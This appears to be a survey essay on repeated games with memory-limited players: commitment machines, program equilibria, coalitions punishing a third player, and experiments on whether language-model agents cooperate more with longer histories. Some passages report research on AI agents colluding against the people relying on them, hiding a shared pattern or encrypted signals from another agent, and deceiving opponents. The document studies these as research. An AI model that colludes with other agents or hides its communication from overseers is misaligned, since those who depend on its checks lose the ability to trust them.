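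In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, being limited to a finite automaton only hurts a player, because the opponent's best reply is the one that is worst for that player. Gilboa and Samet show that an unlimited opponent can hold the limited player to its pure security level, whichever automaton the limited player uses.

The bargaining power comes from commitment, not from a small memory itself. A player is committed when it cannot change its strategy and the other player knows that strategy before choosing its own. A player who can run only one machine is committed to it automatically. An unlimited player could use the same eleven-state machine, and its opponent would give the same reply if it believed that the player would never switch.

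### Computing the best commitment

Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the player who replies the follower. Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, compute the leader's best machine for an endless game with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under simple constraints. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program chooses what share of rounds should have each outcome. With the leader's move written first, let w, x, y and z be the shares of (C,C), (D,C), (C,D) and (D,D). The program maximises the leader's average payoff,

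3w + 4x + z,

subject to the follower getting at least its security level,

3w + 4y + z ≥ 1,

with shares that are not negative and add up to 1. The solution is one third (C,C) and two thirds (D,C), which gives the leader 3⅔. The leader can then turn these shares into a repeating cycle and add a punishment for departing from it.

Zuo and Tang also consider a leader that can record more of the history than its follower can. Such a leader can identify the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it, so extra memory need not be a handicap for a player who can also commit.

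If the game has a known last round, threats of punishment become less effective as the end approaches. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) solves this by having the leader announce a sequence of rounds ordered from worst to best for the follower, and punish any departure for the rest of the game. The sequence ends with at least one round of the follower's favourite outcome, which the follower would lose by departing early.

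For a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, this method gives the following plan:

1. For 66 rounds, the leader defects and the follower cooperates.
2. For 33 rounds, both cooperate.
3. In the last round, the leader cooperates and the follower defects.

The follower earns 103 points, compared with 100 for always defecting. The leader averages 3.63 a round, whereas two unlimited players who could not commit would each average only 1. The plan works only if the leader commits to it, because by the last round the leader would rather defect.

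| Rounds | Leader averages | Follower averages | Leader's shortfall from 3⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 3.63 | 1.03 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 3.663 | 1.003 | 0.004 |

The shortfall here is proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Collina and colleagues prove that their method achieves this rate in every two-player game, but the shortfall can grow exponentially with the number of actions. They also give a randomised method whose guaranteed limit on the shortfall doesn't depend on the number of actions but shrinks only in proportion to 1/T^0.25. Cutting that limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, instead of ten times as many. With three players, even finding an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect an efficient method to exist.

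These calculations assume that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If the follower could earn 1.5 elsewhere, it would reject the offer of 1.2, and the leader would lose the deal.

### When both players commit

Suppose both players commit to the eleven-state machine. Each machine starts by defecting, each treats the other's defection as a refusal, and both defect forever. If a player can instead commit to always cooperating, the choice between demanding and yielding is itself a game:

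| Player 1 | Player 2 | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Demands | 1 and 1 |
| Demands | Yields | 3.6 and 1.2 |
| Yields | Demands | 1.2 and 3.6 |
| Yields | Yields | 3 and 3 |

Game theorists call this structure chicken. Each player wants to demand if the other yields, and to yield if the other demands, so the player whose commitment becomes known first has the advantage. If neither can see the other's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which each demands with probability 3/4. Both players then demand 56% of the time, and each averages a payoff of only 1.65.

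Commitments that depend on the other player's commitment could avoid such clashes, but they can also contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment rather than the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement must name a definite price for every advertisement the other could publish.

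With a rich enough set of such commitments, the players of any two-player game can reach every payoff in the folk theorem without repeating the game. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make conditional commitments of this kind because one program can read another. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that receives the other's code and then chooses an action. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then earn 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program.

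Readable code therefore lets both players commit without either going first, but it doesn't guarantee a fair split. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for programs, under which the lopsided payoffs of 3.6 and 1.2 are also possible in equilibrium. In that equilibrium, player 1's program defects with probability 0.6 and player 2's always cooperates, as long as both players submitted the agreed code.

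Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because two copies that differ only in a variable name will defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average, and every level above copies that cooperation.

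Like tit for tat, Oesterheld's program is hard to exploit. Always-defect earns 1.03 against it. A program that cooperates 40% of the time regardless of its opponent would earn 3.6 against always-cooperate, but it earns only about 1.8 against Oesterheld's program, which responds by also cooperating about 40% of the time. A one-sided demand therefore loses its advantage when the other player's commitment depends on that demand.

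Another approach uses proofs instead of simulation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot that defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-based one can also cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

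Simulation becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if a program has to simulate two opponents, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in an evolving population. They treat this as a possible danger, because agents that are supposed to check each other's work could collude against the people relying on them.

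### Can language models read and write such programs?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate throughout ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

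This only partly tests whether models can read a commitment. For example, always-cooperate and grim trigger get the same label, but a player deciding whether to accept a demand needs to know what happens if it refuses.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs that played a ten-round game and could read their opponents' code. After each game, the model saw the opposing program and the results and rewrote its own program, for ten games in all. Some copies of the model were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception, and others were allowed to deceive.

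In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and mostly settled on variants of tit for tat. They inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and later relied more on the history of play. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. But in a simulated population, either the deceptive or the non-deceptive agents could form a stable majority, so readable code did not reliably eliminate deception. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents that only maximised their payoff came to dominate.

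Agents were committed to these programs for only ten rounds at a time. An agent that expected its opponent to rewrite its own program could refuse a bad deal in one game to get a better one in the next.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's code. This avoids exact proofs, but the player then depends on the model to interpret the code correctly.

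### Is a deployed AI agent committed?

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a player commits itself by delegating its decisions to an agent with irreversible instructions. An AI agent's weights usually stay fixed while it negotiates, but its instructions are rarely irreversible. The operator can edit the prompt, switch to another model or take over the negotiation. If the agent rejects a deal, the operator can run it again from an earlier point and may get a different answer.

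This weakens a one-sided demand. Suppose a supplier's agent uses the eleven-state machine, and the buyer thinks the supplier will eventually replace it with one that cooperates whenever the buyer does. The buyer earns 1 a round by refusing the deal, instead of 1.2 by accepting it, but will earn 3 a round if the supplier gives in. One round of fair cooperation therefore makes up for nine rounds of refusal. The supplier loses 2.6 a round while the buyer refuses, thirteen times the buyer's loss, so it has a strong reason to replace the machine.

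The demand is more credible if changing the agent is expensive or if the supplier has many other customers. If the supplier's agent handles thousands of small contracts, one buyer's refusal may not lead the supplier to review the agent's policy. The supplier may also worry that giving in once would encourage other buyers to hold out. A buyer with a single contract may then do best to accept 1.2, even if its own agent is far more capable.

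The buyer also has to know the supplier's policy. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent's counterpart can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. If the buyer can open new conversations with the supplier's agent, it can test how the agent responds to refusals before the real negotiation. But the agent may respond differently the next time, and the buyer cannot tell whether the operator will change the prompt. The agent can also say "my instructions forbid any discount" whether or not it is true.

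*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests that prompts could serve as the programs in a program game, with a language model interpreting them. This would work as a commitment only if both sides could see the actual prompts and knew which model runs them, and if the operators couldn't change the prompts or the model. If they could, publishing a prompt would reveal the agent's policy but not commit the agent to it.

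### Comparing ways to support cooperation

Operators can also rely on an outside party to enforce an agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with repetition and reputation in four games where selfish players do badly if they meet only once, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

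The models played under several arrangements:

- With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. In one version, they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players could let a mediator choose their moves according to a public plan that depended on who else had delegated.
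- With contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on their actions.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows scores after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Needs enforcement? | Average score | After selection |
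|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | No | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | No | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, longer chain of histories | No | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, if repeated play is likely enough to continue. The large differences in the first column of scores therefore reflect how well these models used each arrangement. Constant defection is also an equilibrium in these games under every arrangement.

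Mediation and contracts did best, but the experiment enforced both perfectly. A mediator could not abandon its published plan, and nobody could refuse to pay. Repetition did almost as well after selection, and it needed no such guarantee.

The models also shared the gains from contracts unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts let players transfer payoffs to each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, give or take about 0.29, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

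## Can several players with more memory coordinate against one with less?

Most of the results so far concern two players. With three players, two can act together against the third, and they can do more harm if they correlate their random choices.

Suppose a supplier has two warehouses and underfills the orders at one of them each day. Two buyers' agents each inspect one warehouse a day, and the supplier loses a point only if both inspect the one it underfilled. If each agent chooses by tossing its own coin, both inspect the underfilled warehouse a quarter of the time, and the supplier averages −0.25 points a day. The average falls to −0.5 if the agents share one coin, because they then both inspect the underfilled warehouse half the time. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses this game, called three-person matching pennies, as its example.

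We call −0.25 the supplier's independent level and −0.5 its coordinated level. The coordinated level equals the mixed security level, because a supplier that picks its warehouse by tossing a coin never averages less than −0.5. A single opponent has nobody to coordinate with, so in that case the independent and coordinated levels are equal.

### Why a full memory prevents coordination

If the buyers' agents could privately share random coin flips, they could hold the supplier to a payoff of −0.5 no matter how much memory it had. The theory assumes instead that each player draws its strategy separately before the game and then communicates only through moves that everyone sees.

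Under these rules, fresh coin tosses are always independent, so the buyers' agents can link their moves only by basing them on earlier moves. A supplier that remembers the whole history has seen those moves too. As Bavly and Peretz explain, given the full history, the other two players' next moves are independent from the third player's point of view. A supplier with full memory can therefore always secure its independent level, but one that has forgotten part of the history may not be able to.

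### Neyman's three-player example

Neyman gives a game in which this difference changes what the players can agree on. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses A or B. The payoffs are in the order of the players:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses A | Player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8 |
| Top, Right | 8, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 8 |
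| Bottom, Left | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 8, 4 |
| Bottom, Right | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |

If players 1 and 2 each toss a coin, all four rows are equally likely, and player 3 averages 5 with either choice. No other pair of independent strategies gives player 3 a lower average. If they share one coin toss to choose between Top-Left and Bottom-Right, player 3 gets 0 or 8 with equal chances and averages 4.

Suppose the players agree to alternate between Top-Right-A and Bottom-Left-B. Players 1 and 2 take turns earning 8, and everyone averages 4. Player 3 can break the agreement by choosing B in a Top-Right-A round, which earns it 8 immediately. If the others can then push its average no lower than 5, it still gains in the long run, so the agreement is not an equilibrium. If they can push its average close to 4, it gains almost nothing, and agreements arbitrarily close to this one become equilibria.

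Without coordination, player 3 must get at least 5, and players 1 and 2 can then earn at most 3 each. Coordination lets them earn nearly 4 each by leaving player 3 with less. The agreements that were possible without coordination remain possible, so the theory does not predict that player 3 will end up with less.

The punishment also hurts players 1 and 2, who both earn 0 while they carry it out, so they might prefer to forgive player 3 if they could reconsider.

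### Recording a cycle and matching it

Player 1 prepares a secret cycle of N coin tosses before the game, as the smaller player did in matching pennies. If player 3 breaks the agreement, the punishment starts:

1. Player 1 plays through its cycle once, with Top for heads and Bottom for tails.
2. Player 2 records the moves.
3. Player 1 repeats the cycle, and player 2 now matches it, playing Left with every Top and Right with every Bottom.

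Player 3 has seen the same moves, but its machine is too small to store them. From the second pass on, the other players' moves look to Player 3 as if they came from a single shared coin.

The game against player 3 is now matching pennies with different payoffs, so the earlier estimate for matching pennies applies. If player 3 has m states, it can average at most

4 + 4√(2 ln m / N).

For a player 3 with 1,000 states, this gives:

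| Tosses in the cycle | Player 3 averages at most | States player 2 needs, roughly | The same memory as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.49 | 10^32 | 14 characters |
| 300 | 4.86 | 10^93 | 39 characters |
| 1,000 | 4.47 | 10^304 | 127 characters |
| 10,000 | 4.15 | 10^3014 | 1,252 characters |

A cycle of 100 tosses may be too short to improve on independent coin tosses, which already hold player 3 to a payoff of 5. A cycle of 300 is long enough. Player 1 needs only about 300 states to repeat it, fewer than player 3 has. Player 2 needs far more because its machine must have a separate set of states for every cycle that player 1 might have drawn.

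In the two-player game, a machine had to be exponentially larger than its opponent to profit from its size. The requirement here is milder. By the formula above, holding player 3 below 5 takes about 22 tosses for every bit of player 3's memory, so player 2 must store about 22 times as many bits as player 3. To hold player 3 to 4.1, player 2 must store about 2,200 times as many.

*Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality* (Neyman and Bavly, 2014) shows that players with more memory can coordinate the moves of players with less during play, while hiding the correlation from an opponent whose memory is in between. A player with little memory can therefore help punish one with more if a third player has more memory still. The paper also proves a folk theorem for games in which an outsider sends public signals to players with limited memory.

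### How large do the machines have to be?

Neyman's conditions depend on where player 3 ranks in size.

If player 3's machine is between the other two in size, the largest machine must outgrow every fixed power of player 3's size as the machines grow. This matches the estimate above, in which the ratio of the logarithms of these two sizes keeps rising as the target gets closer to 4.

If player 3 has the smallest machine, with m states, the other two players' machines only need to grow faster than m log m. Both can contain the same fixed sequence, chosen from those that are safe against every small enough machine, so the two players don't have to record anything or keep the sequence secret. With a well-chosen sequence of 10,000 rounds, they can hold player 3 to a payoff of about 4.7, whichever 20-state machine it uses.

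In both cases, the size of the largest machine must also stay well below exponential in the size of the smallest. Otherwise the two-player results on exploitation apply, and the largest player may be able to predict the smallest one's moves.

Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, observe that little is known about punishment with three or more automata. They study a pair of machines with m states each. A single machine running alone repeats itself within m rounds, but two that respond to each other can follow random-looking cycles of length proportional to m log m. A fixed pair can therefore hold player 3 to its coordinated level whenever player 3's machine is much smaller than theirs. This result does not need the extra logarithm in Neyman's condition.

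The pair can do much more if it secretly chooses its two machines jointly at random before the game. Player 3 then can't earn much more than its coordinated level unless the logarithm of its size is comparable to m log m. Once that logarithm exceeds a certain multiple of m log m, player 3 can predict both opponents, and in Neyman's example it would earn nearly 8. An unlimited player 3 can also predict them in any game that lasts much longer than m log m rounds. But choosing the machines jointly requires the pair to meet privately beforehand, which Neyman's construction does not.

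### When the victim has the longest memory

Bavly and Peretz ask how far two players can coordinate against a third who remembers more than either of them. Players 1 and 2 recall at most the last k rounds, and player 3 recalls m.

Players 1 and 2 draw their strategies independently, so only the k rounds they both remember can link their later moves. Each round of the inspection game has eight possible outcomes, or three bits, so k rounds hold at most 3k bits. The record can also depend on each player's secret draw, which doubles the limit to 6k bits. Averaged over the m rounds that player 3 can remember, this allows at most 6k/m bits of coordination per round, while following the same coin takes one bit per round.

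For long memories, this gives the supplier the following guarantees:

| Supplier's recall, compared with the buyers' | Supplier averages at least |
|---|---|
| 10 times as long | −0.46 |
| 100 times as long | −0.32 |
| 1,000 times as long | −0.27 |
| 10,000 times as long | −0.26 |

As the supplier's advantage grows, its guaranteed payoff approaches −0.25. If its recall is exponentially longer than the buyers', it can predict their inspections and lose nothing.

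These are guarantees, so the buyers may be unable to do this much damage. Still, recalling several times more rounds than the others does not always protect a player. Bavly and Peretz cite a 2013 result by Peretz showing that, for any fixed multiple, there are games in which two players can hold a third close to its coordinated level even though it recalls that many times more rounds than they do. Peretz builds such a game by adding many copies of one of player 1's actions. The copies have the same payoffs, but player 1 can leave more information in the record by choosing among them.

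For three players with equal recall, nobody knows the answer even in the inspection game. The supplier's level lies somewhere from −0.5 to −0.25, and it may not settle at a single value as the memories grow.

Much of the difficulty comes from player 3's own moves. It could use them to record information, for example by playing a certain pattern after the others do something worth remembering. But the others also see those moves and could use them to coordinate. Bavly and Peretz avoid this problem by having player 3 play in long blocks. Before each block, it draws a plan that works whatever the others remember, and it opens the block with a fixed pattern and a counter to find its place.

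The guarantee also holds for finite automata, with the logarithm of the number of states in place of the length of recall. It still holds if the players know the round number, as long as player 3 knows it too. If only players 1 and 2 knew it, they could use it to follow a fixed sequence of actions that would look random to player 3. The guarantee gets weaker with more players, because the upper bound on how much the opponents can coordinate rises in proportion to their number.

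### Codes that a long memory cannot break

Even if player 3 remembers everything, it may fail to find the link if finding it takes too much computation. In *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, Gossner (1998) limits the players to programs that run in a reasonable time and lets them communicate in public. Gossner assumes that there are trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key, and proves a folk theorem in which the other players can hold each player to its coordinated level.

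According to Halpern and colleagues, Gossner showed in 2000 that players can do this by communicating only through their moves. That result covers three players who care only about long-run averages. The encrypted punishment that Halpern and colleagues designed works for any fixed number of players, including when they discount the future.

In Neyman's example, player 1 could send a public key by playing Top or Bottom, one bit per round, and player 2 could send back the encrypted random number by playing Left or Right. If the key and the reply were a few thousand bits each, a few thousand rounds would be enough.

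### What follows for unequal AI agents

An operator can give its agents a shared secret seed, which lets them coordinate against an outsider however much memory the outsider has. The theorems matter for agents that have no private channel, such as those of two buyers who have dealt with each other only through their public inspections.

Such an agent would usually have enough storage to record a cycle, and so would the victim. The agents most at risk are shown only the last few rounds by their operators and given no notes. An operator could protect such an agent by keeping a full log of the other parties' moves, running a program that looks for repeating patterns in it, and telling the agent the round number. These measures would not defeat a well-encrypted exchange between agents that can run code.

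The possible damage is limited because an agent that can draw unpredictable random numbers can always secure its mixed security level, which is 4 instead of 5 in Neyman's example. Such coordination can also be useful, as when two inspectors catch a dishonest supplier twice as often.

The theorems show that such equilibria exist, but not how players would reach one. Player 2 must know in advance that player 1's moves will repeat, how long the cycle is, and when to begin matching it. Two agents that had never agreed on a scheme would have to discover it from moves that look like coin tosses. Sellers' agents that keep prices high together have an easier task, because they don't have to hide a random pattern.

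No published experiment seems to have tested whether language-model agents can conceal a shared pattern from an agent with less memory. The closest is *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that collude against others in competitive games, including one with private hands of cards. It judges collusion against a baseline set of strategies and calls it strong only if both the baseline and the collusive strategies are Nash equilibria. The colluders have secret tools, so the experiment bears on whether agents will use a hidden channel when they have one, but not on whether they could build one out of moves their victim can see.

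## Does a longer memory make language-model agents cooperate more?

In an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players who remember nothing cannot reward or punish each other, so in theory they should defect. Remembering one round is enough to sustain cooperation, and remembering more should do no harm, since a player can ignore the older rounds. A longer memory doesn't improve a player's best reply to an opponent who uses only the last round, so a cooperative equilibrium between players who remember one round would still be an equilibrium if both could remember eighty.

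Constant defection is also an equilibrium at every memory length, so a fall in cooperation with longer memory would be consistent with the theorems. It would still suggest that language models do not choose their strategies the way the theory's players do.

### Up to eighty rounds of history

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, ranging in size from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B (7 billion to about 120 billion parameters). Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds. The prompt instructed each copy to maximise its long-run payoff and gave the chance of another round as 99%. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move.

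In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 200 points for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 300, and the cooperator earned 0. If we rescale the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection to 3 and 1, the other two become 5 and −1, so the defector gains more and the exploited cooperator loses more than with payoffs of 4 and 0. Two grim triggers can still sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half.

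The models also played three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points. Both get the lower claim, and whoever made it also takes 2 points from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection pays 4 each, but the two roles have different payoffs when only one player defects.

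The table gives cooperation rates for some of the 28 combinations of model and game, by the number of visible rounds:

| Game and model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 100% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
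| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 100% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Trust Game, Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 21.8% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Showing the models one past round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had the effect that theory predicts, and all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. Five of them still cooperated almost every time when they could see 80 rounds.

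Part of this jump may come from the prompt rather than the history. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 2.7% of the time when told in its prompt that it could see no past rounds. When told it could see one, it cooperated in every round, including the first, when there was no history yet. This is reasonable, because cooperating in round 1 only makes sense if the other player will remember it.

Results were worse in the other games. Across all four, Liu and colleagues found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. When the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell by more than half in 11 of those 18, and by only three percentage points in the mildest case.

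### What causes the decline?

A long history might confuse a model simply because it makes the prompt longer. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the results with those for ordinary histories:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds only |
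|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

So the length of the prompt is not the main problem. All five models cooperated more with the invented rounds than with two real rounds alone, which suggests that the invented rounds both hid old defections and made the partner look reliable. A sensible player would also respond to a partner who looked reliable, so this test shows that the content of the history matters, but not that the models were wrong to react to it.

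A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the same conclusion. Given two real rounds and 78 invented ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but 3.1% when they mixed the highest and lowest claims.

A second test gave the players unequal memories. In the Trust Game, one copy of the model saw two rounds and its partner saw 80. The copy with the longer history cooperated less in all five models. For Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated 4.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for its partner. However, the copy with the shorter history always played the first role, so the different payoffs of the two roles may explain part of the gap.

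In the public goods game, mixing agents with short and long memories had a less consistent effect. Groups of three GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated 47.4% of the time when all three had a two-round history, and 15.9% when two of them had an 80-round history. But groups of Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated slightly more when one or two members had long histories, and cooperated less only when all three did.

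Liu and colleagues also told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, models cooperated more without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, equally in seven and less in four. The largest difference was in the Trust Game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. Written reasoning therefore often makes the decline worse, but it cannot be the whole cause. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fell from 96.8% with two visible rounds to 25.3% with 80.

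Finally, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning that emphasised future rounds, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and to at least 95.9% in the other three, on which the model had not been trained.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that thinking ahead protects cooperation. They chose the examples for their reasoning and not for the final move, but 98% of examples in this style ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, so we don't know whether it would still punish a defector. If it wouldn't, the fine-tuning has produced something close to always-cooperate, which any opponent can exploit.

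### Why can't the models just ignore the old rounds?

A player in the theory picks the best strategy its memory allows, so it would ignore old defections if paying attention to them made it worse off. A language model does not compare strategies in this way before the game. It produces a move from whatever is in the prompt, so a longer history can lead it to do worse than it would with a shorter one.

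A longer memory can prevent cooperation from recovering. Suppose two agents each cooperate whenever their partner cooperated in at least half of the visible rounds, and both have been defecting for a long time. The models' outputs are partly random, so both may occasionally cooperate by chance. One such round is enough to restore cooperation if they see the last two rounds, but they need 40 if they see the last 80.

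The same rule protects cooperation that is already established. An agent that has seen 80 cooperative rounds will tolerate 40 defections before it stops cooperating, while an agent that sees only two rounds will tolerate one. A longer history therefore makes it harder to leave whichever pattern came first. This would explain why most models kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma while others got stuck in defection, and why identical set-ups sometimes produced very different results when the history was long. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's cooperation across runs was 0.2 percentage points with two visible rounds and 24 points with 80.

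The models' written reasoning suggests that the rule itself can change too. With two visible rounds of the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that cooperating would encourage the others and raise everyone's long-run payoff. With 20 visible rounds, it wrote that it would cooperate only after both of the others had. If all three copies follow that policy, none of them will cooperate first. In round 500 of a game with 80 visible rounds, the model only copied out the last line of the history and defected.

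Liu and colleagues looked for this change by counting words in 378,000 pieces of reasoning. As the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's use of cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand. Words such as "betray" and "risk" also became slightly less common. The model seems to have stopped reasoning about how to cooperate, rather than become more suspicious. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and a model that is already defecting has less reason to write about trust.

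An overly long memory may also reduce cooperation among people. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which it did.

### Would stronger models do the same?

All seven models are well behind today's best. Within the group, larger models did not reliably stay more cooperative. With a longer memory, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated less in three of the four games, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated less in only one. Each result is based on only three runs. For GPT-OSS-120B in the Traveler's Dilemma with 40 visible rounds, average cooperation was 34.2% with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, so the average is a poor predictor of a fourth run.

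Self-play is also a special case because the two copies have the same habits. If one tends to wait for the other to cooperate first, both will wait. A more forgiving partner might break the deadlock, and a long memory might be useful against a more exploitative one.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on frontier models. Recent experiments with stronger models use games too short to fill an 80-round history. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models over ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 over 20 rounds. In CoopEval, repetition greatly increased cooperation, but the models saw only the last three rounds.

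### When even one remembered round hurts

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found a decline in cooperation at much shorter histories. They placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where each could move and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. The payoffs were 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are the familiar 4, 3, 1 and 0 minus two. Each copy was given a personality as scores for traits such as agreeableness.

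| Remembered rounds with each neighbour | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% |
| 1 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 7.8% |

This looks like the opposite of what theory predicts, but even the agents without memory could respond to a defector or move away, because their prompts listed what each neighbour was currently doing. On average, half of the agents also began by defecting, so the first rounds they remembered contained many defections. And because agents lost a point when both defected but lost nothing when alone, leaving could be better than staying to repair a relationship. With three remembered rounds, the agents scattered and mostly defected.

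When Hishiki and colleagues removed the personalities, memory still had some effect, but cooperation largely persisted. So the same model with the same history can behave quite differently depending on how the prompt describes the model.

### Forgiving, forgetting and erasing

An older experiment shows how a single defection can determine the rest of a game. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against an agent that defected in the first round and cooperated after that. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine, as grim trigger would. It kept defecting under nearly all the changes that Akata and colleagues made to the labels, the order of the options and the units of the payoffs.

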